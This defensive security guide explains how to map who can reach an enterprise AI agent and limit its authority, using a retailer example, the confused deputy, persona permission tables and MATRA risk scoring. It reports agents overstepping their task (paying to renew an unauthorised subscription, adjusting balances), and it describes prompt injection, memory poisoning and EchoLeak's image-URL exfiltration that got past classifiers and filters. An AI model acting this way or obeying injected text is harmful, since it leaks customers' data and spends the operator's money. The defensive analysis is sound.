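# Mapping who can reach an enterprise AI agent and limiting its authority to legitimate purposes

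## Who an enterprise agent serves and why its permissions are hard to set

An enterprise AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on a company's behalf. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can look up a record, send an email, change a setting or move money. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, triage support tickets and write code. Most of these jobs require access to systems that hold sensitive data or can cause lasting effects. How much access an agent should have, and for whose benefit it may use that access, are questions of access control, a long-established part of computer security. The way agents work makes the usual access control methods harder to apply.

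### How an agent works

The language model reads text and writes text, including structured requests to run a tool. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database query or a payment. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Many agents also have a memory, which keeps facts from one conversation to the next. To use other systems, the agent needs credentials, which are the keys, passwords or tokens those systems accept as proof of who is calling.

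An online retailer might use an agent for customer support. The agent reads orders and customer records, writes replies and issues refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the model requests an order lookup, and the harness queries the order database with the agent's credentials and returns the details as text. The model may then request a refund, ask for a photograph or look up something else first, since no programmer set the sequence of steps in advance.

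Companies have given credentials to software for decades, usually through service accounts, which are identities that programs use to sign in to other systems unattended. The Hacker News' *Who Approved This Agent?* (2026) describes these accounts as typically built for one purpose and tied to one application. A nightly job that copies orders into the accounting system, for example, runs the same code every night, so an administrator can read the code, list the calls it makes and permit those. An agent's code fixes only which tools the model can choose from, and the calls the model makes depend on what it reads.

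OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invoice desk where a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would see that renewing it is a new commitment and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because no rule covers the case. An agent may infer that renewal helps it keep processing invoices, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount could both fall within the agent's limits, even though the company never authorised it to enter into a contract.

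### Operators, users and personas

The operator is the organisation that deploys and configures the agent and is responsible for it. In the example, the operator is the retailer, even if it rents the model and the hosting from someone else. A user is a person who makes requests to the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that both constrain what the agent should do, because a user may ask for something that the operator's policy prohibits, and an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use.

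An entitlement is what a person or system may do in the company's systems, with or without the agent. Authority is what the agent is able and permitted to do at a given moment. For example, a customer was already entitled to see her own orders before the retailer introduced an agent and gave it authority to read everyone's orders.

A retailer with a million customers cannot write a separate policy for each one, so it writes policies for classes of users. A persona is a class of people or systems that can reach the agent in the same way and with the same entitlements, such as signed-in customers. The idea comes from ordinary access management. The US General Services Administration's draft *Public Identity and Access Management Process Guide* advises agencies to attach permissions to personas (a vendor, a member of the public, a delegate who acts for someone else) and then assign each user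 to one or more personas.

Vendors also use "persona" to mean the agent's own job. Cequence (2026), a security company, sells a feature called Agent Personas, in which the operator describes a job in plain English and the product exposes only the tools that fit it. Its example is a customer-service agent that can read customer records but cannot change them. Microsoft's *Workload team personas for AI workloads* uses the word in a third sense, for the people and automated processes that build and run an AI system, and leaves user personas out of scope. The trade site NHIMG warns that definitions vary across vendors.

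The two main senses of "persona" need separate names. Here, "persona" alone means those who reach the agent, and "agent persona" means a written definition of the agent's own job, including whom it serves and which tools and data it may use. If the retailer confuses the two, it could write an excellent agent persona, with every tool listed, and still not have decided whether to answer a woman who writes in about her husband's order.

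### Interaction surface and attack surface

The interaction surface is every channel through which a persona can legitimately send something to the agent or receive something from it. The attack surface is every channel, intended or not, through which someone could make the agent act or disclose information against the operator's purposes.

Suppose the retailer's agent reads the support inbox. The retailer opened that inbox for customers with questions about their orders, so for them it is part of the interaction surface. But anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model, even if they have never bought anything, and all of these people are on the attack surface. So is someone who never writes to the retailer but whose message a customer forwards. Surapani and colleagues likewise observe that an inbox the agent reads from is also a source of hostile instructions. A list of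 the agent's intended users would therefore miss most of the people who can influence it.

OpenAI's guide uses a similar-sounding term, "reachable surface", for the data, systems and destinations that the agent can reach, rather than for who can reach the agent. A security team needs to know both, because the risk from a stranger's email grows with what the agent can do after reading it.

### How companies normally limit access

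A valid login completes only authentication, which establishes who is calling. Access control also requires a separate check, authorization, which decides whether that caller may do what it asks.

The guiding principle for authorization is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to least privilege critical for agents. One of its examples of violating the principle is a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the data of the person asking.

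Role-based access control is the most common way to apply the principle. An administrator defines roles, attaches permissions to each role, and assigns people or programs to roles. The retailer might have a "support clerk" role that permits reading orders and issuing refunds of up to $100. When a clerk moves to the warehouse, the administrator updates the clerk's permissions by changing one assignment. For agents, Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends roles that match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than whole teams. It also describes how roles gain more permissions than they need. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role to get started, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants write access that is wider than the fixes require and is never narrowed.

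OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account at another service without learning their password. The account holder or an administrator signs in to the service and approves a list of named permissions, called scopes, such as "read orders" or "issue refunds". The service then gives the application a token and checks on each call that the token includes the required scope. Scopes tend to be coarse. A scope for reading orders usually covers every order the account can access, even if the agent needs only one. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai of the security firm Sequretek says that agents receive such permissions when someone creates them, and that the permissions may be broader than any single task requires because it is difficult to define access for one task.

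Roles and scopes both describe kinds of operation, so a token with the refund scope allows a refund whether the customer's claim about a broken kettle is true or made up.

### The confused deputy

Permissions that look correct can also produce the wrong result when a program works for several people. The classic account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

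Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Engineers wanted the compiler to record statistics about its use, so they gave it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

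The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did and used it on the user's behalf. The compiler was a confused deputy, a privileged program that uses its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both Tymshare and whoever ran it, with no way to state which it was using for a given write. Checks inside the compiler would not have helped much, because a ban on the whole directory would have blocked people with legitimate access to it, and a list of sensitive files would have needed an update with every new file.

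Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to declare which authority it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy later preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

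The retailer's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Suppose a customer asks it for another customer's delivery address. She isn't entitled to that record, but the agent has the authority to read it, and the database receives only the agent's credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a malicious insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, regardless of who asks.

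### Prompt injection

Hardy's user had to run the compiler to misuse it, but an agent can take direction from people who are not its users because of how its prompt is assembled. Google's *Focus on Agents* explains that the application combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and other material, such as memory and outside information, into a single prompt. Developers can mark the boundaries between these parts, which Google calls critical, but the model still processes everything as one sequence of text.

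Prompt injection is text placed in the agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A user can type the text directly, or it can arrive in something the agent reads, as when an agent monitoring a mailbox opens a phishing email containing instructions to download malware. Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as a variant of the confused deputy, in which outside content causes the agent to misuse the authority of the person it is working for. This view seems more useful to an operator, who can seldom change how the model reads its input but can change what the agent is permitted to do afterwards.

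### Why the permissions are hard to set

The easiest agents to govern are personal ones, which The Hacker News describes as working within their owner's permissions and losing access when the owner does. The retailer's agent, by contrast, serves both customers, who may see only their own orders, and support staff, who may look up anyone's. If it uses one set of credentials for everyone, those credentials must give access to every order, which is more than any customer should have. Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated permissions or a mix of the two. After an incident, the logs may therefore show which tool ran but not who authorised it.

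An obvious remedy is to run the agent with the permissions of whoever is asking. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes a product that takes roughly this approach. One control determines who may invoke an agent, another sets whose identity it runs under, and a third can limit its roles to a subset of the user's. Running the agent with the user's permissions removes much of the confused-deputy problem for employees who have accounts in the relevant systems.

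Without that last control, it does not keep the agent to its job. Cequence's *Agent Personas* (2026), a white paper, describes an employee with write access to the billing system who deploys an agent to summarise support tickets and draft replies. The agent inherits the write access, comes across a refund dispute and adjusts the customer's balance. The case is hypothetical and Cequence sells a product to address the problem, but the mechanism is plausible. The agent does not exceed the employee's authority, since the employee could have made the same adjustment by hand, but changing balances was not part of the agent's task.

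Customers pose a different difficulty because they often have no permissions to inherit. The buyer of the kettle has no account in the refund system. She is entitled to have her own order refunded under the retailer's terms, but there may be no role or scope that records this. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026), a formal model of how authority passes along a chain of requests, allows for this by counting the operations someone is entitled to cause as well as those they perform directly, though the retailer still has to record those entitlements.

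Prompt injection can succeed even when the agent's permissions exactly match the user's. If a member of staff asks the agent to summarise the inbox, and one email contains instructions to refund a stranger, the agent could follow the email and issue the refund under the staff member's identity.

The retailer's security team therefore has to establish who can reach the agent, including strangers and other systems as well as the intended users, and what each may properly obtain through it. The team also has to decide what the agent is for and record that in a purpose statement, which is the operator's account of the agent's job, whom it serves and what it must not do. Then it has to find out whether the resulting limits hold when a customer is persistent, an email carries hidden instructions, or the agent hands a refund to another agent with its own credentials.

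## Listing the people and systems that can reach the agent

A security team can work out who influences its agents in five steps. It finds the agents, lists what each one reads and can do, lists who can write to anything the agent reads, groups those writers into personas, and records what each persona may cause the agent to do. The order matters because the team can't list who can write to a channel it doesn't know about.

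### Finding the agents

The retailer knows about its support agent because it commissioned the agent, but employees can install or build others without telling anyone. Columbus (2026) reports in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* that a Fortune 500 company turned on an agent-discovery feature in August 2026 and found 18,000 agents active on its endpoints (computers and other devices), though it had approved only 300. The count comes from a keynote in which the security vendor CrowdStrike launched the product that produced it, so it may well be an extreme case.

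Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) gives much smaller numbers from another vendor, Nudge Security. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. CrowdStrike counted agents on company devices, while Nudge's figures cover 15 platforms and include agents that employees build inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools. Those agents run on the platform's servers, where endpoint tools miss them. Many also use the login of whoever built them, so no new account appears in the company's identity provider, the system that manages its accounts.

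A search therefore has to cover several places:

- On company devices, endpoint software can look for known agent programs. Microsoft (2026), announcing its Agent 365 management product, described finding local agents on Windows machines, starting with the open-source assistant OpenClaw. It also planned to map each agent's device, identities and reachable cloud resources.
- In cloud accounts, the team can pull lists of agents from each provider. Agent 365 has a preview feature that does this for Amazon's and Google's agent platforms.
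- In business platforms, someone has to open each admin console, list the agents and find out whose access each one uses. More than half of the organisations with agents in Nudge's data had them on at least two platforms.
- Among OAuth grants, the team looks for AI tools that employees have connected to their email, files or code. A grant lasts until someone revokes it, and the data moves directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network.
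- From the internet, the team can look for agent infrastructure that it has exposed by accident. The security firm Bishop Fox publishes an open-source tool, AIMap, for this.

The team should also look for servers that supply tools to agents. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a Salt Labs survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, in which 33% had found an unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured MCP server in the past year.

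Any search for agents will soon be incomplete. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects employees to keep adopting AI services faster than organisations can assess them. Each agent in the inventory therefore needs a named owner who reports changes. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio agent security* (2026) lists ten common mistakes in agents built with the company's low-code tool, including agents whose owners have left. Such agents may keep running and reading data with nobody responsible for them.

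### Listing what the agent reads and what it can do

For each agent, the team lists the input channels, tools, memory and triggers. The retailer's support agent has a chat window for signed-in customers, a contact form that delivers to the support inbox, the inbox itself, a staff console, a tracking feed from the delivery company and a connection to the finance department's agent. Its tools can read an order, read a customer record, draft a reply, send a reply, issue a refund and change the agent's settings. The agent also keeps notes on past conversations.

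A trigger starts the agent when an event occurs, without a request from a user. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that in Copilot Studio the event can be a new file, a completed task or the passing of ten minutes. The trigger sends the agent a message, called a payload, that contains data about the event and can include instructions from the agent's author. Anyone who can create the file can therefore start the agent and may supply part of the text it reads. These triggers can use only the credentials of the employee who built the agent, so the inventory should record whose credentials each trigger uses.

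The tool list has to come from the running configuration as well as the design document. Microsoft reports that MCP tools may be active by default, be carried over when someone copies another agent, or stay connected after they are no longer needed. TechInformed reports that joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends a software bill of materials for agent workflows. This detailed inventory of software components would include the third-party tools that the agent loads.

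### Questioning an agent from outside

A company that buys an agent may have no access to its configuration. Samson's *Interrogators* (2025), a study from the security training organisation SANS Institute, introduces Agent Interrogator, an open-source program for this situation. The program uses a language model to send an agent questions through its ordinary chat interface. The questions cover general capabilities first, then the specific tools behind each one, and the program builds up a structured list over several rounds.

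Samson tested it on three versions of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent, with 20 runs on each. The basic version had two tools, and the program found both in 19 runs. It missed both in the remaining run, which Samson attributes to a transient error. Another version also had Gmail tools from an MCP server, and its written prompts did not describe them. The program found nine of this agent's tools in every run, but it found the tools it reached later less often. It found one tool for removing labels in 75% of runs, another in 55%, and the tool for replying to an email in 45%. The last version had no tools, so that Samson could check for false positives. The program reported none in any of the 20 runs.

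Samson blames the missed tools on a limit of five rounds per run, which was too low for a long tool list. Adding rounds or repeating runs costs more, but relying on one run would be unwise. At a 45% detection rate, a single run will probably miss the reply tool, which can send data out of the company. If five runs are independent, all five would still miss it about one time in twenty.

The clean result on the agent without tools is encouraging, but with only 20 runs, a true error rate of up to about 14% is still plausible. An agent with no tools also doesn't test whether the program garbles real ones, and the program did record a malformed version of a real tool's name in 3 of 20 runs. According to the *Agent Interrogator* project page, the current release merges repeated descriptions of the same tool into one record. The page also lists two missing features. The program can't yet question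 agents behind the one it is talking to, and it can't get past guardrails, so an agent that refuses to discuss its tools may reveal less.

This method shows what an agent can do, but the team still has to find out who can make it do those things. A newer open-source tool, WebAgentAudit, comes closer to answering that question. According to Trickest, a company that packages the tool, it tests an agent from the position of a website visitor, including the page and the guardrails around the agent.

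### Listing who can write to each channel

For each channel, the team identifies who can send text through it and traces the content that arrives to the person or system that wrote it. An order record that looks like internal data can contain a delivery note typed by the customer, and a support employee's request may include a paragraph from a stranger's email.

Outsiders are easy to forget because they have no account. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* advises operators to require authentication on all channels, but the retailer can't do that for its contact form or support inbox, because people who have lost their passwords also need help. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a replica customer-service agent that emailed customer data to an attacker after a single malicious message.

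The employee who built the agent also belongs on the list, even if they never use it. Microsoft describes a support worker who connects a help-desk agent to a company database and turns off authentication because the agent is "only" for internal use. If such an agent also runs on its builder's credentials, every user inherits the builder's permissions. The builder may still be able to edit the agent's instructions after moving to another job.

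Tool suppliers can write to the model directly because they write the descriptions an agent reads to decide when to use each tool. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious MCP server can hide instructions in these descriptions. A supplier might therefore influence every conversation in which its tool is available without sending any messages.

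Scheduled jobs and other agents pass on text that originated elsewhere. A nightly job might tell the retailer's agent to summarise the day's complaints, so the input comes from the job's author and every customer who complained. The finance agent likewise passes on what it has read, including suppliers' invoices, so the retailer has to list everyone who can write to the finance agent as well as the finance agent itself. In the Salt Labs survey that ITPro describes, 77% of respondents had agents that work through other agents, tools and APIs in an order that no one team had planned.

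### Using component maps as a checklist

Two academic surveys map the attack surface by the parts of the system, which helps a team decide where to place controls. Chu notes that earlier surveys sort threats by type of attack. Chu's survey reviews 116 papers and divides an agent into seven layers: the underlying model, its reasoning, its memory, tool execution, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside software and models, and governance, which includes logging and accountability. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, follows the path of a request and marks ten attack surfaces along it, including retrieved documents, tools, cloud connections and memory. Chu also argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another, but this follows almost directly from assuming that the control reads only its own layer's data and that the attack leaves no trace there.

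Both surveys also classify people and systems, but too coarsely to set permissions. Chu ranks developers as the most trusted, followed by the operator, users, and finally the environment, meaning web pages, emails and tool results. Other agents get only the trust that their role gives them, and suppliers get none by default. Dehghantanha mentions four classes of adversary but describes five: outside attackers, people who control content the agent reads, supply-chain attackers, insiders, and compromised services. Chu's single class of users would include both the retailer's signed-in customers and its support employees, despite their different entitlements.

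A map of personas can also miss attacks, because it is organised around who is sending a message now. Chu describes attacks in which a hostile document plants an entry in the agent's memory and the agent acts on it weeks later, in an unrelated session where the sender could be an innocent customer. The retailer can cover this case by treating memory as a channel and counting everyone whose text has ever led the agent to save a note among its writers. More generally, it can check its list of channels against the component map and its list of writers against the adversary classes.

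### Grouping the writers into personas

Job titles are the easiest way to sort people because the personnel system already holds them, but customers, strangers and the delivery company's system have no title at the retailer. Titles can also hide old access, since an agent may keep the same permissions when its builder changes roles, according to Help Net Security.

Entitlements are a better basis, since they describe what the agent's limits are meant to respect. But companies often grant far more than people use. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites a 2026 report by the security company Cyera, which found that people never use 96% of enterprise permissions and that 31% of workers can change or delete data, though most don't. An agent that inherits those permissions can use all of them. If the retailer copied its support employees' permissions into a persona,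 it would copy the unused ones too.

Entitlement also doesn't capture how a request arrived. The woman with the broken kettle is owed the same refund whether she signs in or sends an email, but an email is much weaker evidence that she is the one asking. Grouping by trust in the channel solves this problem, but it can put people who need different permissions in the same group. For example, a support employee and an administrator might sign in to the same console with equally strong authentication. A well-protected channel can also carry untrusted text, as when an employee pastes in a customer's message.

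The retailer can group people by their entitlements, remove the entitlements each job doesn't need, and split a group wherever its members can reach the agent through a channel with weaker authentication. The kettle buyer then belongs to the signed-in customer persona when she uses her account and to the anonymous visitor persona when she sends an email. Titles such as "support manager" remain useful as group names.

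### Separating agents from pre-written workflows

Systems need their own classes because they differ in how predictable they are. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a Microsoft system that controls access to cloud network equipment. It has more than 20 agents, more than 60 pre-written workflows and 123 human users, and it distinguishes four types of actor:

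| Actor | How it identifies itself | Permission to make changes | Why the operator trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Company account with multi-factor authentication | Full, subject to role | Authentication and training |
| AI agent | Its own identity plus that of the person it acts for | None (read only) | Authority delegated by a person |
| Service | Its own managed identity | Limited | Engineers reviewed its code |
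| Playbook | A system identity | Limited | People wrote and tested its steps |

A playbook is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed, tested and approved. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the designers don't let it change network equipment itself. When an agent finds a fault, it triggers a playbook to make the repair. The retailer could handle refunds the same way, with the agent requesting a refund and a fixed workflow checking the order and paying it. Because the agent would supply the order number, the workflow would also have to check that the order belongs to the person asking.

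Malik and colleagues also give a matrix of each actor's access to five categories of service. It is less strict than the "read only" label suggests. Agents may write to telemetry and ordinary corporate systems, subject to further checks, but not to core platforms or network devices. The system recorded no unauthorised writes in eight months. That is a good result for a live deployment, although it is partly due to agents having no write access to the most sensitive systems.

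The taxonomy is a good starting point for systems but needs additions for a public-facing agent. Its human actors all operate the company's own infrastructure. The retailer has to divide "human" into customers, employees and strangers, and add outside systems such as the delivery company's.

### Recording what each persona may cause the agent to do

The retailer identifies seven personas and records each one's channel, how it proves its identity, and which operations it may cause the agent to perform. In the table below, "own" means the operation may involve only that customer's orders, record and correspondence.

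| Persona | Read order | Read customer record | Draft reply | Send reply | Issue refund | Change settings | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor | no | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Signed-in customer | own | own | own | own | own | no | 5 |
| Support employee | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 5 |
| Support manager | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 5 |
| Administrator | no | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
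| Delivery company's system | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Finance agent | yes | no | no | no | no | no | 1 |

Of the 42 cells, 18 are allowed and 24 are forbidden. Anonymous visitors include everyone who uses the contact form or writes to the inbox. The agent may draft replies to them from public information, and an employee decides whether to send each one. The administrator can change settings but can't use the agent to look up customers, because configuring the agent doesn't require it. If the employee who built the agent still maintains it, they belong in the administrator row too. Support employees and managers have identical rows because they differ only in how large a refund they may approve.

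The delivery company's row is empty even though its system sends messages all day. The agent may use a tracking update to tell a customer where her parcel is, but the update itself should never cause a refund or an email. A tool supplier's row would also be empty. These rows are worth including because a persona that may send information but cause no action is easy to leave off a list of users.

If the agent runs on a single service account that can perform all six operations, the account enforces none of the 24 forbidden cells, because the systems behind the tools receive only the agent's credentials. Narrowing the account's permissions doesn't solve the problem, because removing any operation would block at least one persona that needs it.

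The retailer also has to forbid much more than the table suggests. If it has a million customers, "own" in a customer's read-order cell means that the customer can read their own orders but not those of the other 999,999. The retailer therefore needs a check on which order the agent requests, in addition to the permission to call the order lookup. Malik and colleagues found the same with network equipment, where an agent allowed to query devices could have listed the entire network if nothing restricted which devices it could query. In their system, most refusals came from checks on the details of a call, such as which environment it would affect.

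The column for changing settings is easy to fix, because only the administrator needs to change them and can use an ordinary admin page instead of the agent. Removing the settings tool from the agent eliminates 6 of the 24 forbidden cells, since no message can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. In the other 18, the agent needs the permission to serve one persona but must not use it for another.

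## Finding where one persona can borrow another's authority

After removing the settings tool, the retailer still has 18 forbidden cells in which the agent holds a permission that the persona lacks. In each of them, someone could borrow authority through the agent. The security team can find these cells by comparing permissions one cell at a time, but it also has to consider permissions in combination, because many attacks need two or three of them. It then has to decide which routes to close first.

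### Testing one cell at a time

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal test for a confused deputy. They describe permissions as a set R of ordered pairs, where a pair (s, t) belongs to R if s has permission to access or influence t. Let u be the signed-in user who made the request, a the agent, and x the resource that the agent accesses in response. The agent has acted as a confused deputy if

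(u, x) ∉ R and (a, x) ∈ R.

The requester has no access to the resource, but the agent does, and the request makes the agent use that access. For example, an employee who can't open the HR database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent can open the database because it needs it for administrative work.

The same test applies to the patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance. An insider outside the privileged IT group, who had no right to delete firewall logs, asked the agent to delete them, and it did. It could do so because the organisation had given it write access to the whole file system so that it could install patches. A team could have found this route before anyone used it by noticing that people outside IT can reach an agent that can write to the logs. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, which would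 prevent the agent from deleting them no matter who asks.

At the retailer, the finance agent may read orders but may not cause refunds, while the support agent can issue them. Both conditions hold if a message from the finance agent leads to a refund. They also hold if the administrator gets the support agent to look up a customer's record.

For signed-in customers, the team has to apply the test to individual records. These customers may read their own orders, so the test shows no violation when x is "the order database". It does show one when x is another customer's order.

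R must also include what each persona is entitled to cause through the agent, as the retailer's table does. If R covered only direct access, the test would flag the kettle buyer's legitimate refund as an attack.

Siu and colleagues limit their definition to authenticated requesters, which leaves out anonymous visitors. They classify an attack as indirect prompt injection when an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction and the action doesn't serve the user's task. They include the second condition because outside text often contains instructions the agent should follow, such as the steps of a recipe the user asked it to cook from. When listing routes in advance, though, the retailer can compare permissions the same way for every persona, signed in or not.

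This comparison is easy on paper but much harder while the agent runs, because someone has to know whose words caused the action. The framework assumes an ideal function that identifies the responsible input, but Siu and colleagues accept that a perfect version may not exist. When an employee's request and a stranger's email sit in the same prompt, software may not be able to tell which one led to a refund.

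### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the retailer also lets its agent read support tickets, open files on a shared drive and send email. Anyone can write a ticket, but reading one reveals no secrets. Opening a file is safe as long as its contents stay inside the company, and sending email is safe if the agent has nothing confidential to send. With all three permissions, the agent could read a stranger's ticket, follow an instruction in it to open a customer list, and email the list to the stranger. A reviewer who considered each permission separately could reasonably have approved all three.

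Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The retailer's agent has all three even without the shared drive, because strangers can write to the inbox and the agent can read orders and customer records and send replies. The outgoing channel is probably the easiest of the three to restrict, since the retailer can't stop reading the inbox and the agent needs the records to answer customers.

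The trifecta describes data theft. An attacker who wants to take money or cause damage needs only a way to put text in front of the agent and a tool the agent can use to do something valuable. For example, the agent can send a refund to a stranger without revealing any private data.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to an older one, collusion between phone apps, where one app can read email credentials, another can reach the internet, and together they can leak the credentials. In the paper's smart-home example, guests may leave messages for the owner, but only the owner may have the front door opened. One agent has both the message tools and the door tools, so when the owner asks to hear a guest's message, the agent can take it as an instruction to open the door. In the paper's tests, a simple version of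 this attack remained highly feasible against a model that its developers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection.

Ji and colleagues also use a stricter definition of privilege escalation, which covers any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's task. It would include the balance adjustment in Cequence's ticket-summary example, which the confused-deputy test allows. But applying the definition requires knowing that smallest set, and they acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance.

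In another scenario, the Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that deploys an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To reduce friction, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit logs look legitimate because they record a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work.

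The tool was low-risk only when judged by its own permissions. The agent that reads its output can make payments, but the tool's supplier should never cause one, so the supplier's row in a persona table would be empty. The team would need to repeat this comparison whenever the agent gained a permission or a tool, which the organisation in the scenario never did.

### Ranking the routes with MATRA

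A large company could find hundreds of such routes, and it can't close them all at once. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, describe a method for ranking them, based on a risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has four steps:

1. **Rank the assets.** The team draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and lists what needs protection, such as databases and credentials. People who know the business rate the harm as low, moderate or high if someone exposed each asset, altered it or made it unavailable. The team keeps only the threats with a plausible motive and a way in, plus accidents.
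2. **Draw attack trees.** Each tree starts from one harm, such as the theft of customer data. Below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each one, then the specific openings in this system. "Instructions hidden in a support email" is one such opening.
3. **Estimate likelihood.** For each opening, the team compares the attacker's skill with the skill required, and judges how likely the attack is to get past existing controls. An attacker will choose the easiest opening, so each objective takes the highest likelihood among its openings. The attacker must achieve every objective, so the whole scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives.
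4. **Recompute with controls.** The team adds a proposed control, revises the openings it affects, and calculates the risk again.

Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, scores run from 1 to 9.

Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, in a modelled deployment. A solo developer runs an online booking platform and uses the agent to manage it. The agent can run commands, browse the web, send messages and query the live customer database, and it reads and answers support email. The analysis covers seven assets and nine harms, eight of them rated high. The published scores for three of these harms show how much the choice of control matters:

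| Harm | Cause | Controls added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Network sandbox | 9 | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Sandbox, email allow-list and cleaning of the agent's output | 9 | 3 |
| Disruption of bookings and payments | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
| Corrupted booking records | Accident | Read-only database access | 6 | 3 |

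The sandbox runs the agent's commands in a container without network access. This blocks one way to send customer data out, but the messaging tool runs outside the container, so the agent can still email the data. The agent can also put data into the URL of an image in a chat message, and the developer's chat program loads the image automatically. Blocking one of these routes leaves the score at 9 because the attacker will use the easiest one that remains. An allow-list of email recipients and a filter on the agent's output address the other two. Even with all these controls, a successful injection remains likely because the agent's job includes reading customers' emails.

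The final score of 3 looks optimistic for a support agent. The attacker in this scenario is a customer, and the agent is supposed to answer customers. If the allow-list includes customers, the attacker could receive other people's records in an ordinary reply. The retailer's chat window has the same problem, since it also replies to whoever asks.

A more useful control would check that each record belongs to the customer asking for it. The retailer could add "obtain the record" to the tree as a third objective. If the check reduces the likelihood of that objective to low, the score falls from 9 to 3, even if manipulating the agent and receiving its answer both remain easy.

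The corrupted-records case involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The command cancels paid bookings too, and the payment system tries to refund them. Read-only access prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues suggest another control that would still allow the task: a person confirms each change before the database saves it.

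The starting score of 6 is also debatable. The method takes the worst impact rating across all causes, so this accident gets the high rating given to deliberate corruption. The paper's table rates accidental corruption as moderate, which would give a score of 4 before the control and 2 after it.

The scores are better for comparing controls than for measuring absolute risk, because they rest on expert judgement and a high-impact harm can never score below 3, however good the controls are. Van hamme and colleagues warn that the calculation may understate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact, and they have tried it on only one agent. For the retailer, each forbidden cell can be the top of a tree, with the persona in that row as the threat source.

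### EchoLeak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports a flaw of this kind that the security firm Aim Labs discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats to answer questions. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone who could email an employee could reach it.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If she later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved the email as relevant, instructions in the email could make Copilot place confidential data in the web address of an image in its answer. Her browser would then send the data to the attacker when it tried to load the image. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter on outside links, and a browser rule that restricted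 where images could load from.

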